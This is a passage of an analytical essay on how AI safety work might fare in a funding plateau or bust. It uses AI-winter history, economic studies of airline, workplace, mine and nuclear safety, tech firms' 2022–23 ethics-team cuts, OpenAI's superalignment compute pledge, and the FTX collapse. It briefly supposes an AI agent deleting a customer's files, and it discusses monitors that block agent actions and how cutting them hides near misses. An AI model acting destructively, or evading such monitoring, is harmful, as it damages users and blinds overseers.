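Haigh writes that AI became more varied during the second winter because researchers lost faith in the methods that had dominated the field. Neural networks had vanished from the main AI textbooks by the 1980s, and a leading 1983 textbook dismissed them in two sentences. By the mid-1990s they were back in university courses. Methods based on probability also spread. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published long short-term memory, a type of neural network that later became central to speech recognition and translation.

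But two of the most important ideas came before the worst of the slump. In 1986, the year conference attendance peaked, David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published their influential paper on backpropagation, the standard way of training networks with several layers. Judea Pearl had been developing Bayesian networks, which update probabilities as evidence arrives, since the mid-1980s, and published his main book on them in 1988. Both ideas developed outside the expert-system boom, so independence from the dominant approach contributed more to them than a shortage of money did.

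The new methods also needed far more data and computing power than researchers had at the time. About 26 years passed before image-recognition results in 2012 persuaded most of the field of backpropagation's value. During a plateau, safety researchers would probably not have to wait for compute, but they would need the freedom to work on methods that the labs did not yet want.

### What is different today

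In the early winters, AI had few customers and depended heavily on governments. According to National Academies Press' history of federal computing research, most federal money for AI came from DARPA and other parts of the Defense Department, so a few officials could halt much of the field's research. Today more than a billion people use AI, and the labs earn tens of billions of dollars a year from it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent as much as DARPA's extra $1 billion on research compute alone about every 19 days, before adjusting for inflation.

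Products with this many users would survive a plateau, and companies would still have to keep them reliable and block misuse. That gives some safety work a protection that AI research lacked in 1974. It does little to protect research on future systems, which would still depend on what managers and donors expected to happen.

Private money also brings risks that DARPA's grants did not. DARPA could end a project without bankrupting its suppliers' lenders, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) warns that a crash in today's partly debt-financed boom could spread through the wider economy. It could hit the labs, their investors and the donors who fund outside research in the same year. Safety researchers would then have fewer other sources of funding than earlier computer scientists, who could rename a project and apply to another agency.

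## Do firms short of money cut safety? Evidence from airlines, factories and nuclear plants

AI safety work has never gone through a long downturn, so nobody can measure how it would fare in one. Economists have decades of data on whether firms in other industries become more dangerous when money is short. Most studies find that the firms do, usually by a modest amount. The exceptions, in mining and nuclear power, help explain when safety and profit go together.

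The main difficulty is that poor safety can also reduce profits, since a crash brings an airline repair bills, damages claims and higher insurance premiums. Bad managers could also cause both. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) describes the ideal experiment, which would give extra cash to one of two identical firms at random and then compare their injuries. Nobody can run that experiment, so each study approximates it in a different way.

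### Airline profits and accidents

An early study by Golbe (1986) found no link between airlines' profits and accidents. It compared 11 large US airlines in 1963–66 and again in 1967–70, according to *Fear of Flying?* (Rose 1991), a review of research on airline safety. More profitable airlines had slightly more accidents, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

Golbe's sample was probably too small to find an effect. At the average accident rate in Rose's later data, 11 airlines would have about 60 accidents in four years. If the poorer half of the flights had 7% more accidents than the richer half, the gap would be two accidents, but chance alone would typically produce a gap of about eight.

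*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 airlines from 1957 to 1986, measuring their financial health by operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs but before interest and tax. To keep accidents from affecting the profit figures, Rose compared each year's accidents with the previous year's margin. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents the following year, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42 for an airline with the average record of the 1980s.

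Rose also compared each airline with its own long-run average, which removes any lasting differences in management quality between airlines. The estimated effect became larger and more precise. But a change of managers during the period could still have affected both profits and safety.

Even this sample, with just under 1,000 accidents, was barely large enough to detect the effect. A 7% gap between two halves of the sample would be about 34 accidents, and chance alone would typically produce a gap of 31. In Rose's simplest model, the result narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

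The effect seemed to come from small and medium-sized airlines. Rose also examined incidents, which are hazardous events that end without serious harm. One extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at the smallest airlines in the sample, but higher profits were associated with more reported incidents at the largest. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may inspect them more closely.

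Tougher price competition after the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978 did not make flying more dangerous overall. Rose's review reports that established airlines had 54% fewer accidents per million departures in 1979–85 than in 1970–78. Accidents that began with equipment failure, where poor maintenance should show up, fell by 71%. Better technology probably explains much of this. New airlines did worse. A passenger on one of 19 new jet carriers had a one in 870,000 chance of dying on each flight, compared with one in 7.4 million across all US jet carriers, although the figure for the new carriers rests on only three fatal accidents.

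Dionne, Gagné and colleagues (1997), in *Debt, moral hazard and airline safety*, objected to Rose's use of operating margin because an airline that skimps on maintenance looks more profitable until something fails. If this happened often, Rose probably underestimated the effect, because some of the profitable airlines were dangerous. Dionne and colleagues used debt instead. As Cohn and Wardlaw summarise the results, debt had some effect on accidents, but only at airlines whose debts exceeded their assets, which is where the theory of risk-shifting predicts an effect. Debt is also an imperfect measure, because an airline may borrow to pay for an accident.

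### Airline service before and during bankruptcy

Researchers have far more data on baggage handling and delays than on crashes. Phillips and Sertsios (2011), in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, followed 21 US airlines from 1997 to 2008. Every quarter, they estimated each airline's chance of default from its debts and share price. The table shows what their results imply for an airline that starts with average service.

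| | Healthy | 60% chance of default | Bankrupt but still flying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishandled bags per 1,000 passengers | 5.8 | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| Average delay of late flights, minutes | 52 | 65 | 43 |

Bad service could itself drive an airline towards default, so Phillips and Sertsios needed something that affects default risk but does not directly affect service. They chose the share of an airline's assets that creditors could recover if it closed. An airline with many aircraft to offer as security can borrow more, which raises its risk of default when business turns bad. But aircraft bought years ago should have little to do with how well it handles bags this quarter. Phillips and Sertsios then used only the part of default risk that this share predicts.

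Their findings depend heavily on this method. Without it, the effect of distress on service is smaller and no longer statistically significant. The effect also lost significance when they examined delays route by route and accounted for problems shared across an airline's routes.

The same airlines cut their fares by about 28% when they were close to default. Phillips and Sertsios argue that a lack of cash alone cannot explain this, since a firm doesn't need cash to lower its prices. The airlines seem to have been trading future revenue for sales now. Passengers discover poor service only after buying a ticket, so an airline that lets its service get worse is in effect "taking an involuntary loan from consumers".

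Service was worst as bankruptcy approached and recovered during it, because the managers' incentives changed. Under Chapter 11 of US bankruptcy law, a company stops paying most of its creditors while it reorganises. Its managers must persuade a judge that it can survive, and creditors who expect to own it afterwards want it to keep its customers.

A failing AI lab might follow the same pattern. Bankruptcy would give it relief from its compute bills and a strong reason to keep its products reliable. But a judge could assess whether the lab can keep its customers without checking whether it studies the risks of future models.

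### Cash and injuries at work

Cohn and Wardlaw studied about 25,000 American workplaces owned by 2,251 companies between 2002 and 2009, using injury records that employers must keep by law. When a company's debt as a share of its assets rose by 22 percentage points (one standard deviation), injuries rose by 5.6% the following year. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work rose by 6.5%.

Injuries did not predict more debt the following year, which suggests that accidents were not causing the debt. The evidence on cash was weaker. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but the link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time.

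They therefore looked for events that gave some companies more or less cash for reasons unrelated to safety. They matched affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones and compared the changes in injuries. The table scales each result to a change in yearly cash flow equal to 14.6% of a company's assets, which is again one standard deviation.

| Event | Effect on cash | Change in injuries | Main weakness |
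|---|---|---|---|
| A tax holiday in 2004 for profits brought home from abroad | Companies with foreign profits gained | −8.7% | These companies may differ from others in hidden ways |
| The credit freeze of 2007–08 | Companies with a lot of debt falling due lost | +11.9% | Injuries in the two groups were already on different paths |
| The rise in oil prices in the 2000s | Oil producers gained, and could spend more at their other businesses | −8.4% | The affected workplaces belonged to only 19 companies |

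None of these tests is conclusive alone. But the three events mostly affected different companies, and a hidden cause would have had to push the results in the same direction each time.

Employers had good reason to prevent these injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate very roughly that each one cost a company $99,000 in lost value, through lower productivity and the higher wages that people demand for dangerous work. The companies still allowed more injuries when they were short of money. So making a firm pay for the harm it causes may not be enough to prevent it if the firm needs cash before safety spending would save it money.

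Safety cuts can also be hard to see. Cohn and Wardlaw found that companies generally do not track what they spend on safety. Most AI labs don't either. An earlier study by Filer and Golbe (2003) found that firms with more debt broke fewer safety rules. Its sample was small, but both results could be right, since a company can cut training or supervision without breaking any rule. A lab could likewise keep to its published safety policy while giving each test less time and fewer people.

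Lenders can add to the pressure. Many loans contain covenants, which are promises such as keeping debt below a certain multiple of earnings. If a company breaks one, its lender can demand repayment, which gives the lender a strong say in how the company is run. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that injuries and illnesses among rank-and-file workers increase after such violations, and attributes this to pressure to cut costs. This supports the idea that a safety cut at Anthropic would be more likely to come through a refinancing than a shareholder vote. Lenders could prompt such a cut without mentioning safety.

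### Pressure at profitable firms

A firm can neglect safety without being short of money. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) studied companies whose profits matched or only just beat stock analysts' forecasts. Many such companies have strained to meet the forecast, because even a slight miss can make the share price fall sharply. About one worker in 24 was injured at these companies, compared with one in 27 at companies that missed the forecast or beat it comfortably, according to OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*. The injury rate was therefore about 12% higher, or 5% to 15% higher after allowing for other differences.

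Accidents are unlikely to have caused this pattern, because an accident costs money and would push a company below its forecast, while the companies that fell short had fewer injuries. A busy period is a more plausible alternative explanation, because it could raise both profits and injuries. Caskey and Ozel did find that heavier workloads partly explained the pattern, along with unusual cuts in spending on things like training and supervision.

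Madsen, of Brigham Young University (BYU), found a similar pattern among 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. BYU reports that airlines were most likely to have an accident when their profits were close to target. Accidents became 7% less likely for every 10% that profits were above or below it. Perhaps managers stop straining for a target they cannot reach. Rose's method could not have detected this pattern, because it assumed that more profit has the same kind of effect at every level.

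On this evidence, a lab just short of its target could be more worrying than one far short of it. During a plateau, a lab with public shareholders would face pressure to meet its targets every quarter, even if it had plenty of cash.

Safety can also get worse when business is good. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025) studied American metal mines in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*. Higher metal prices give a mine more cash to spend on safety, but they also increase the revenue it loses for each hour spent on safety instead of digging. World markets set these prices, so accidents at one mine have little effect on them. When prices rose, mines had substantially more injuries and broke more safety rules. But when a mine got more cash without its output becoming more valuable, injuries fell.

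A plateau would combine these two effects. During fast progress, a lab can lose its lead by spending an extra month on testing, much as a mine loses more revenue from an hour of maintenance when copper prices are high. A lab would lose less by delaying during a plateau, so it might test more if it still had money. An investment bust would be worse for safety because labs would have less cash while customers wanted the product as much as ever. In the mines, the value of lost production mattered more than the shortage of cash, but metal mines rarely face bills as large as a lab's compute commitments.

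### Nuclear plants after deregulation

Nuclear power is the best-known case in which safety held up under competition, contrary to expectations. From the late 1990s, regulated utilities sold about half of America's reactors to independent companies. The utilities could pass their costs on to customers, but the new owners had to sell electricity at the market price. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compares the reactors that were sold with those that were not, before and after the sales, to remove trends that affected the whole industry. Unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions all became less common at the reactors that were sold, and workers received less radiation.

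Hausman (2014) attributes the improvement to the cost of shutdowns. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so each idle day loses the owner revenue and saves little in running costs. An event that closes the plant for weeks can cost far more in lost sales than in repairs. This gave owners a reason to maintain their plants better, and output rose by about 10 percentage points at the same time.

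Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered problems with the data and methods. They found a much smaller improvement, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply. Even on Lei and Tsai's account, safety did not get worse, so the dispute is over whether competition helped or made no difference.

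Hausman describes these reactors' operating profits as tremendous, so the study tests how the profit motive affects safety, not how a shortage of money does. Its data cover minor events, and nobody can directly measure whether a disaster became less likely. The owners' incentive to keep plants safe depended on a regulator that could close an unsafe one. An owner about to shut a plant for good might skip repairs, because it would have no future profits to protect.

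### What an accident would cost a lab in lost sales

An AI lab's finances resemble a reactor's in one way: both have large fixed costs and serve each customer fairly cheaply. Anthropic's revenue was about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. In the first half of the year, the compute used to serve customers cost about 15% of revenue. If that share held, a day with no service would deprive Anthropic of about $157 million for its other bills. Anthropic therefore has a strong financial reason to prevent any failure that would take its models offline.

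A price war in a plateau could remove more than half of the benefit of avoiding an outage. If prices halved and use stayed the same, losing a day of service would cost about $65 million, because revenue would halve but the cost of serving customers would not.

Few accidents would take a lab completely offline. If one model proved dangerous, the lab would probably withdraw it and offer customers the previous version, which in a plateau would be nearly as good. That would make it easier to withdraw a dangerous model, but it would also give the lab less reason to prevent the problem beforehand.

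OpenAI's training pause in summer 2026 was a different kind of stoppage, because the company lost development time while its existing products stayed on sale. Losing two weeks hurts a lab racing to build a better model, but would matter much less in a plateau.

### Who watches

Outside scrutiny seems to limit the damage from financial pressure. Caskey and Ozel's summary of their study, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), reports that the link between forecasts and injuries was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries raise workers' compensation costs more, and at firms with large government contracts. Governments often refuse to buy from companies with poor safety records. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds fewer injuries at companies that more analysts follow, particularly where unions are weak. Managers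 also discussed safety more on calls with investors when more analysts took part, which is some evidence that the result doesn't just reflect analysts preferring well-run companies.

Regulators may matter most before a product is in use. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that reactors whose operating licences took longer to approve later had fewer reportable safety events. The delay may not have caused the difference, though the result held under many statistical controls.

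Frontier labs face weaker scrutiny than airlines or reactors. A nuclear inspector can have an unsafe plant closed, while METR can only publish its conclusions, and the auditors that labs have promised to hire don't have to publish theirs. Governments could have more influence by refusing to buy from careless labs, as they do with careless employers.

Insurers could also discourage firms from cutting safety. Rose lists lower premiums among the rewards for a safe airline. Insurers can set those premiums sensibly because they have decades of crash records, but they have no similar record of AI catastrophes.

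Insurance required by law may cover only a small part of a disaster. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) examined the Price-Anderson Act, which required American nuclear plants to carry about $660 million of insurance and limited their liability beyond that. The insurance would have paid for less than 7% of the damage from a $10 billion accident. The threat of paying damages therefore gave owners little reason to prevent the worst accidents, which left most of that job to the regulator.

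### Failures that customers notice

When an AI agent deletes a customer's files, the customer usually finds out within hours, knows which product did it and can move to a rival. Funding for work to prevent such failures should therefore hold up reasonably well in a plateau, as long as the lab expects to stay in business. A lab that could no longer attract customers with better models might even spend more on making its existing ones dependable.

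Financial distress would weaken this protection but not remove it. In the studies of airlines and workplaces, a fairly large decline in a firm's finances raised accidents, injuries and lost bags by 5% to 35%. No study found that firms abandoned safety. A struggling lab would have less scope than an airline to save money by cutting quality at its customers' expense, because they pay as they go and can leave before the lab has gained much. It could still cut back on checks whose absence customers would take months to notice.

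### Catastrophes that a lab could never pay for

A lab has almost none of these reasons to guard against a rare catastrophe. Suppose a lab near failure drops a safeguard, which adds a 1% chance of disaster each year. The saving appears in the next quarter's accounts, and the lab has a 97% chance of avoiding the disaster for the next three years. OpenAI's money would last about that long at this year's burn rate. If no disaster happened, the lab's managers would probably conclude that the safeguard had been unnecessary. Shavell's judgment-proof problem also applies, since the lab could never pay for the damage.

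The mistake would not show up in statistics either. Rose needed data from 30 years and nearly 1,000 accidents to detect a modest effect of profits on airline safety. There are only a few frontier labs, and the safeguard is meant to prevent even one disaster. So none of these studies can show whether financial trouble makes catastrophes more likely, in AI or in any other industry.

Hausman assumes that nuclear plants with fewer minor events also have a lower risk of disaster. This is reasonable for a reactor, where a badly maintained pump can cause either, but less so for AI. A model could be polite, accurate and popular with customers and still be able to help someone attack a power grid. During a plateau, a lab's everyday reliability could improve while its protection against catastrophe got worse.

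Near misses are the best substitute for evidence from disasters. In the early 1980s, the airlines in Rose's data reported about 87 incidents and three accidents per million departures, so incidents gave an earlier and clearer warning. AI labs have near misses too, such as the agent actions that Anthropic's monitor blocks. But incidents enter the data only if someone reports them. International flights had no more than 5% of the reported incidents expected on similar domestic flights, and Rose suspects that the FAA heard about fewer of them. At a lab, the systems that prevent harm also record the near misses. A lab that saved money by checking fewer of its agents' actions would find fewer problems, and its safety record would seem to improve.

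## Safety teams at technology companies in a downturn and in a boom

Technology companies have disbanded safety teams in both downturns and booms. In the downturn of 2022 and 2023, several large companies disbanded teams that worked on AI ethics or harmful content. In the boom that followed, OpenAI promised a large amount of compute to safety research, but it refused many of its new safety team's requests for chips and dissolved the team within a year.

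These companies resemble AI labs more than airlines or mines do, but AI models improved quickly in both the downturn and the boom, so neither was a plateau. The ethics teams worked mostly on problems such as biased algorithms, not on catastrophes. They are still a useful comparison because their work, like much safety research at the labs, brought in no revenue and sometimes required asking colleagues to slow down.

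### The cuts of 2022 and 2023

In September 2022, Meta disbanded its four-year-old Responsible Innovation team, a group of about two dozen engineers and ethics specialists who looked for possible harms in its products. Meta had just announced its first fall in revenue since going public, and its shares had lost more than half their value that year (Taylor, 2022, *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*). The company did not promise everyone on the team another job. It said most of them would continue similar work in "more issue-specific teams", according to Android Central's *Meta is disbanding the team responsible for making its products more ethical*.

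Elon Musk dismissed about 3,700 people, almost half of Twitter's staff, within days of buying the company in late October 2022. They included the entire machine-learning ethics team. Musk said he had no choice because the company was losing more than $4 million a day, The Quint reported. But the team had known before the takeover that Musk meant to get rid of it, and had hurried to publish months of research (Bove, 2023, *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*). Its leader, Rumman Chowdhury, said people mistook ethics work for part of a "woke liberal agenda" (Berkman Klein Center, 2023). Twitter's losses may therefore have been only part of the reason he cut the team.

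The table adds three other companies. Most of the details come from a March 2023 Financial Times report, which Creatori di Futuro reposted as *Big tech companies cut AI ethics staff, raising safety concerns*.

| Team | Staff before | What happened | Company-wide layoffs | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Responsible Innovation | About 24 | Disbanded, September 2022 | 11,000 (13%), two months later | Similar work would continue in other teams |
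| Twitter, machine-learning ethics | Unknown, but small | Dismissed, November 2022 | About 3,700 (almost half) | Heavy losses |
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | About 30 in 2020, 7 by late 2022 | Eliminated, March 2023 | 10,000 (under 5%) | Responsible AI work now sat in product teams |
| Twitch (owned by Amazon), ethical AI | Unknown | Eliminated, March 2023 | Part of wider layoffs | The economy |
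| Google, responsible AI | Unknown | Some staff dismissed, early 2023 | 12,000 at its parent company (about 6%) | Disputed the report and said it was still investing |

Four of the five companies eliminated a whole team while keeping at least half of their workforce. These cases may overstate how vulnerable safety teams were, because reporters wrote about the teams that disappeared and not about those that survived. Microsoft said fewer than 10 people lost their jobs in its final cut and hundreds still worked on responsible AI. If "hundreds" meant at least 200, the cut removed less than 5% of its responsible AI staff, roughly the same share as across the company. VentureBeat reported that Meta also dismissed an entire 50-person research team that worked on machine-learning infrastructure, so small central research groups may have been at risk whether or not they worked on safety.

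The teams that police harmful content were much larger, and they too seem to have been cut disproportionately. Shorenstein Center's *Information quality may decrease as companies cut back on trust and safety* reports that Twitter fired 80% of the engineers who did this work and that Google laid off a third of one such unit. Twitter kept shrinking after November 2022, so the 80% figure may not be comparable with the "almost half" of the first round. Meta's layoffs also ended work on a tool that would have let outside fact-checkers comment on questionable articles. AllSides' *Tech layoffs ravage the teams that fight online misinformation and hate speech* (2023) reports that engineers had spent half a year building the tool and were ready to launch it.

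### Microsoft's layoffs and its rush to ship

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped product designers apply the company's AI principles, which many designers found too vague to use. In October 2022 a reorganization left the team with about seven people. John Montgomery, a vice-president for AI, told the team that Microsoft's leaders were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers "at a very high speed", according to a recording that Platformer obtained for *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. He said that much of the team would move elsewhere in the company because of that pressure. When one employee asked him to reconsider, he refused. He promised that the team would not disappear, but Microsoft eliminated it five months later.

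By then Microsoft had announced 10,000 layoffs, which it attributed to the economic downturn and "changing customer priorities", according to IBTimes' *Microsoft Axes AI Ethics And Society Team As Part Of Mass Layoffs* (2023). Lack of money is a poor explanation for cutting the ethics and society team. Seven employees at an assumed $300,000 each would have cost about $2 million a year. Microsoft had invested $11 billion in OpenAI, and it told investors that each percentage point of search market share it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year.

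The layoffs may still have determined when Microsoft cut the last seven jobs. A small team without its own product is an easy choice for managers who have to cut a set number of jobs. But the larger cut came in October, three months before the company announced the layoffs, and the only reason given on the recording is the hurry to ship.

The team's advice could also hinder a launch. It had tested Bing Image Creator, which used an OpenAI model, and found that naming an artist in a prompt could produce pictures almost indistinguishable from that artist's work. It recommended blocking the names of living artists. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in several countries without blocking them. Microsoft said it had changed the tool to address the team's concerns.

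### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced that Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead a new team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for this problem. The New Yorker later estimated that the promise might be worth more than $1 billion.

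The promise covered only the compute OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023, not its future supply. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source who said OpenAI never told the team how it would spread the 20% over the four years. The promise could have meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or very little until the fourth year.

Kahn spoke to six people familiar with the team's work, and all of them said it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but managers routinely turned down the superalignment team's requests. In 2026 The New Yorker reported that the team had received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, mostly on its oldest chips (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*). When Leike complained, Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, reportedly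 told him that the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it kept the better chips for work that made money.

The table compares the reported amount with the three readings, on the assumption that OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023 and twice as much by the following spring.

| Reading of the promise | Owed in the first year, units | Share of OpenAI's compute by spring 2024 |
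|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 10% |
| 5% every year | 5 | 2.5% |
| 1% or 2% a year at first, most of it in the fourth year | 1 to 2 | 0.5% to 1% |
| Reportedly received | 2 to 4 | 1% to 2% |

On these numbers, OpenAI kept its promise only if it planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year. If its compute had quadrupled instead of doubling, the team would have received 4 to 8 units, which could satisfy the 5% reading but not the 20% one. Even a generous promise of this kind quickly becomes a small share of a growing company's compute. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, 20 units would be only 2.5% of the total by the fourth year.

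In a 2024 letter released by Senator Schatz's office, a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the promise. OpenAI replied that the 20% had always been for safety work across the whole company rather than for one team. Altman repeated this on social media on 1 August, NDTV reported, but left out the words "secured to date", which made the promise sound bigger than it was.

The original announcement partly supports OpenAI, because it said that many teams would contribute. But OpenAI reserved the compute for "superintelligence alignment" and described safety work on current products such as ChatGPT as separate. Counting ordinary product safety towards the 20% would therefore be a very loose reading of the promise. OpenAI has not published figures on how much compute other teams spent on superintelligence alignment.

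### How the team ended

Sutskever and Leike announced they were leaving in the same week of May 2024. OpenAI then dissolved the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Altman and Brockman responded that OpenAI needed to keep improving its safety work. They wanted that work to rely more on testing models under development and less on theories about future ones.

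Office politics also played a part. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and stopped working at the company after Altman returned. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble getting chips got worse after that, because nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue for them. Another said the trouble had existed from the start.

Safety staff kept leaving after OpenAI disbanded the team. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), a former researcher said that nearly half of the OpenAI staff working on the safety of highly capable future AI had left by August 2024.

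### Shortage of money or pressure to ship

Meta's cut fits the first explanation best, because it followed a fall in revenue and there is no sign that the team was delaying a product. But the company had already begun to reorganize by June 2022, a month before it reported the fall. Meta (2022) announced that it was moving its separate Responsible AI group into another team and handing much of its AI work to product groups, arguing that a central AI organization had found it hard to work closely with them.

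Safety teams can be at risk even when a company has plenty of money, and OpenAI is the clearest example. It was growing fast and had Microsoft's backing, but it was short of chips, and any chip the superalignment team used could not be used to train or run a product. Similarly, metal mines had more injuries when prices rose, because the output lost to each hour of safety work was worth more. Microsoft's October reorganization also fits this pattern, though the scarce resource there was time.

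Being short of money or being in a hurry can apparently be enough to make a company give up its safety team. These few cases cannot show which pressure is stronger, because all of them ended with the loss of a team. A proper test would also count the companies that faced either pressure and kept their safety teams, but nobody seems to have collected those figures.

A plateau would probably do more to relieve the pressure that hurt the superalignment team than the pressure that hurt Meta's team. Labs would have less reason to rush out each new model, and chips might be plentiful. But a lab with falling revenue could still decide, as Meta did, that it had too many employees.

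### Moving safety staff into product teams

Meta and Microsoft said that product teams would take over some of the work. Twitch made its product teams responsible for bias in their AI, according to an unnamed source in the Financial Times report that Creatori di Futuro reposted. OpenAI similarly moved its superalignment researchers into its wider research division. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI also split the work of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, among existing teams in 2026, though it denies having disbanded the team.

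There is a reasonable case for this. TNW points out that colleagues can file warnings with a central team and then forget them. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes also saw possible benefits in the 2024 move, but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

Moving safety staff into product teams puts them under managers who have products to ship, and it also makes cuts harder to see. If Microsoft moves an ethicist to a product team and that person spends the next year on ordinary design work, the company has in practice cut safety work, but its count of people responsible for safe AI may not fall. None of these companies has published the information needed to check whether moved staff still do safety work.

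### What makes a safety budget hard to cut

A legal duty is the most obvious protection, because breaking the law can cost more than obeying it. The companies had few such duties when they made these cuts. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks such as disinformation, began to apply to them only in August 2023. DataEthics' *Big Tech Is Cutting Down on Ethics* notes that many ethics teams were an optional addition to the legal compliance staff.

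AI labs now have more legal duties, but the penalties vary widely. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue for developers of general-purpose models, or about $1.5 billion on annual revenue of $50 billion. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, limits penalties to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Such laws mostly require a lab to assess risks, publish documents and report incidents. They do not specify how many researchers it must employ, so it could comply with a much smaller team.

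Safety work is also harder to cut when a company cannot release a product without it. OpenAI had to test GPT-6.1 Astra before releasing it, and cancelled the release when the results were bad. In contrast, OpenAI could launch products without waiting for the superalignment team's results, and Microsoft's ethics team could only advise.

Companies under pressure can bypass or rush even required safety checks. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified in 2026 that Microsoft had released GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's safety board had evaluated it, according to NeuronFeed. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI safety-tested GPT-4o, its main new model of May 2024, in a single week. Requiring a test protects the people who run it, but doesn't ensure they have enough time to do it well.

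The third protection is usefulness to customers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. OpenAI listed this among its methods for aligning AI, and it also helped turn language models into popular chatbots. A lab that stopped using it would soon have a worse product. Customers had no immediate use for the work of the superalignment team, which studied what to do when AI becomes too capable for people to judge its answers.

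The superalignment promise also helped OpenAI keep staff, according to Leike, who told The New Yorker that it was "a pretty effective retention tool". Much of that benefit came from announcing the promise, so OpenAI could get it without providing the chips.

### The work that is easiest to cut

The table rates the main kinds of safety work at a lab on these three protections. The ratings are rough judgments and would change if the law did.

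| Work | Legal duty | Needed for release | Helps the product | How easy to cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training models to follow instructions | Little | Yes | A lot | Hard |
| Blocking dangerous or illegal requests | Some | Usually | Somewhat | Fairly hard |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Some | Usually | Little | Hard to drop, easy to shorten |
| Monitoring a lab's own AI agents | Little | No | Somewhat | Fairly easy to reduce |
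| Ethics advice to product teams | Little | No | Little | Easy |
| Research on controlling future, more capable models | Little | No | Little | Easiest |

Research on future models comes last because a lab could stop it without breaking a law, delaying a launch or losing a customer. The same is true of some ethics advice, but that advice concerns products already on the way to customers, who may complain if the products harm them.

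A firmer promise could give safety research some of the protection it lacks. OpenAI's 20% compute pledge would have been harder to get out of if the company had said how many chips the team would get each quarter and let an outsider check. The team would also have needed the right to use those chips without asking the executives who wanted them for products.

A plateau could make such a promise much cheaper to keep. If the compute was worth $1 billion over four years, it would have cost OpenAI about $250 million a year. Paying 25 researchers an assumed $1 million each would have added $25 million a year. A lab with idle chips could supply the compute almost free, but it would still have to pay the researchers, and its managers might see less reason to do so if they no longer expected superintelligence soon.

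## The collapse of FTX and the donors behind outside safety research

Safety researchers outside the labs don't compete with product teams for chips, but many of them depend on a few rich donors. In November 2022 one of the largest sources of this money, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went bankrupt. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was later convicted of fraud. AI models were improving quickly at the time, so the collapse shows what happens when safety funding disappears for reasons unrelated to AI progress.

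### What the Future Fund paid for

FTX's charitable arm launched the Future Fund in February 2022 to support work on humanity's long-term prospects. The fund planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year (Howcroft, 2023, *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*). By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022, *Future Fund June 2022 Update*). Of these, 76 went to work on artificial intelligence and totaled about $20 million, or 15% of the money. By September the fund's total had reached $160 million (Fortune, 2022). FTX separately invested $500 million in Anthropic, 25 times what the Future Fund had awarded for AI by June.

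The fund mattered most to people starting out. It gave more than 100 outsiders budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars to pass on to projects they knew about, and usually approved their choices within 72 hours. Of its 262 awards, 119 were for less than $50,000, totaling only about $2 million. These smaller awards included more than 20 grants to students for summer research, mainly on AI safety. Larger awards included $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell's mathematics department and $5 million for Ought, which was building a research assistant based on a language model.

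The other main funder was Open Philanthropy, which directs the giving of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It recommended more than $650 million of grants in 2022, mostly for causes such as global health. About 30% of its funding up to then had gone to what it called longtermist work, which covered AI risk, pandemics and building a community of people to work on them. If that share held in 2022, Open Philanthropy spent about $195 million on this work that year. The Future Fund had awarded $160 million for a similar mix of causes in about six months.

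### Grants that never arrived and grants that had to go back

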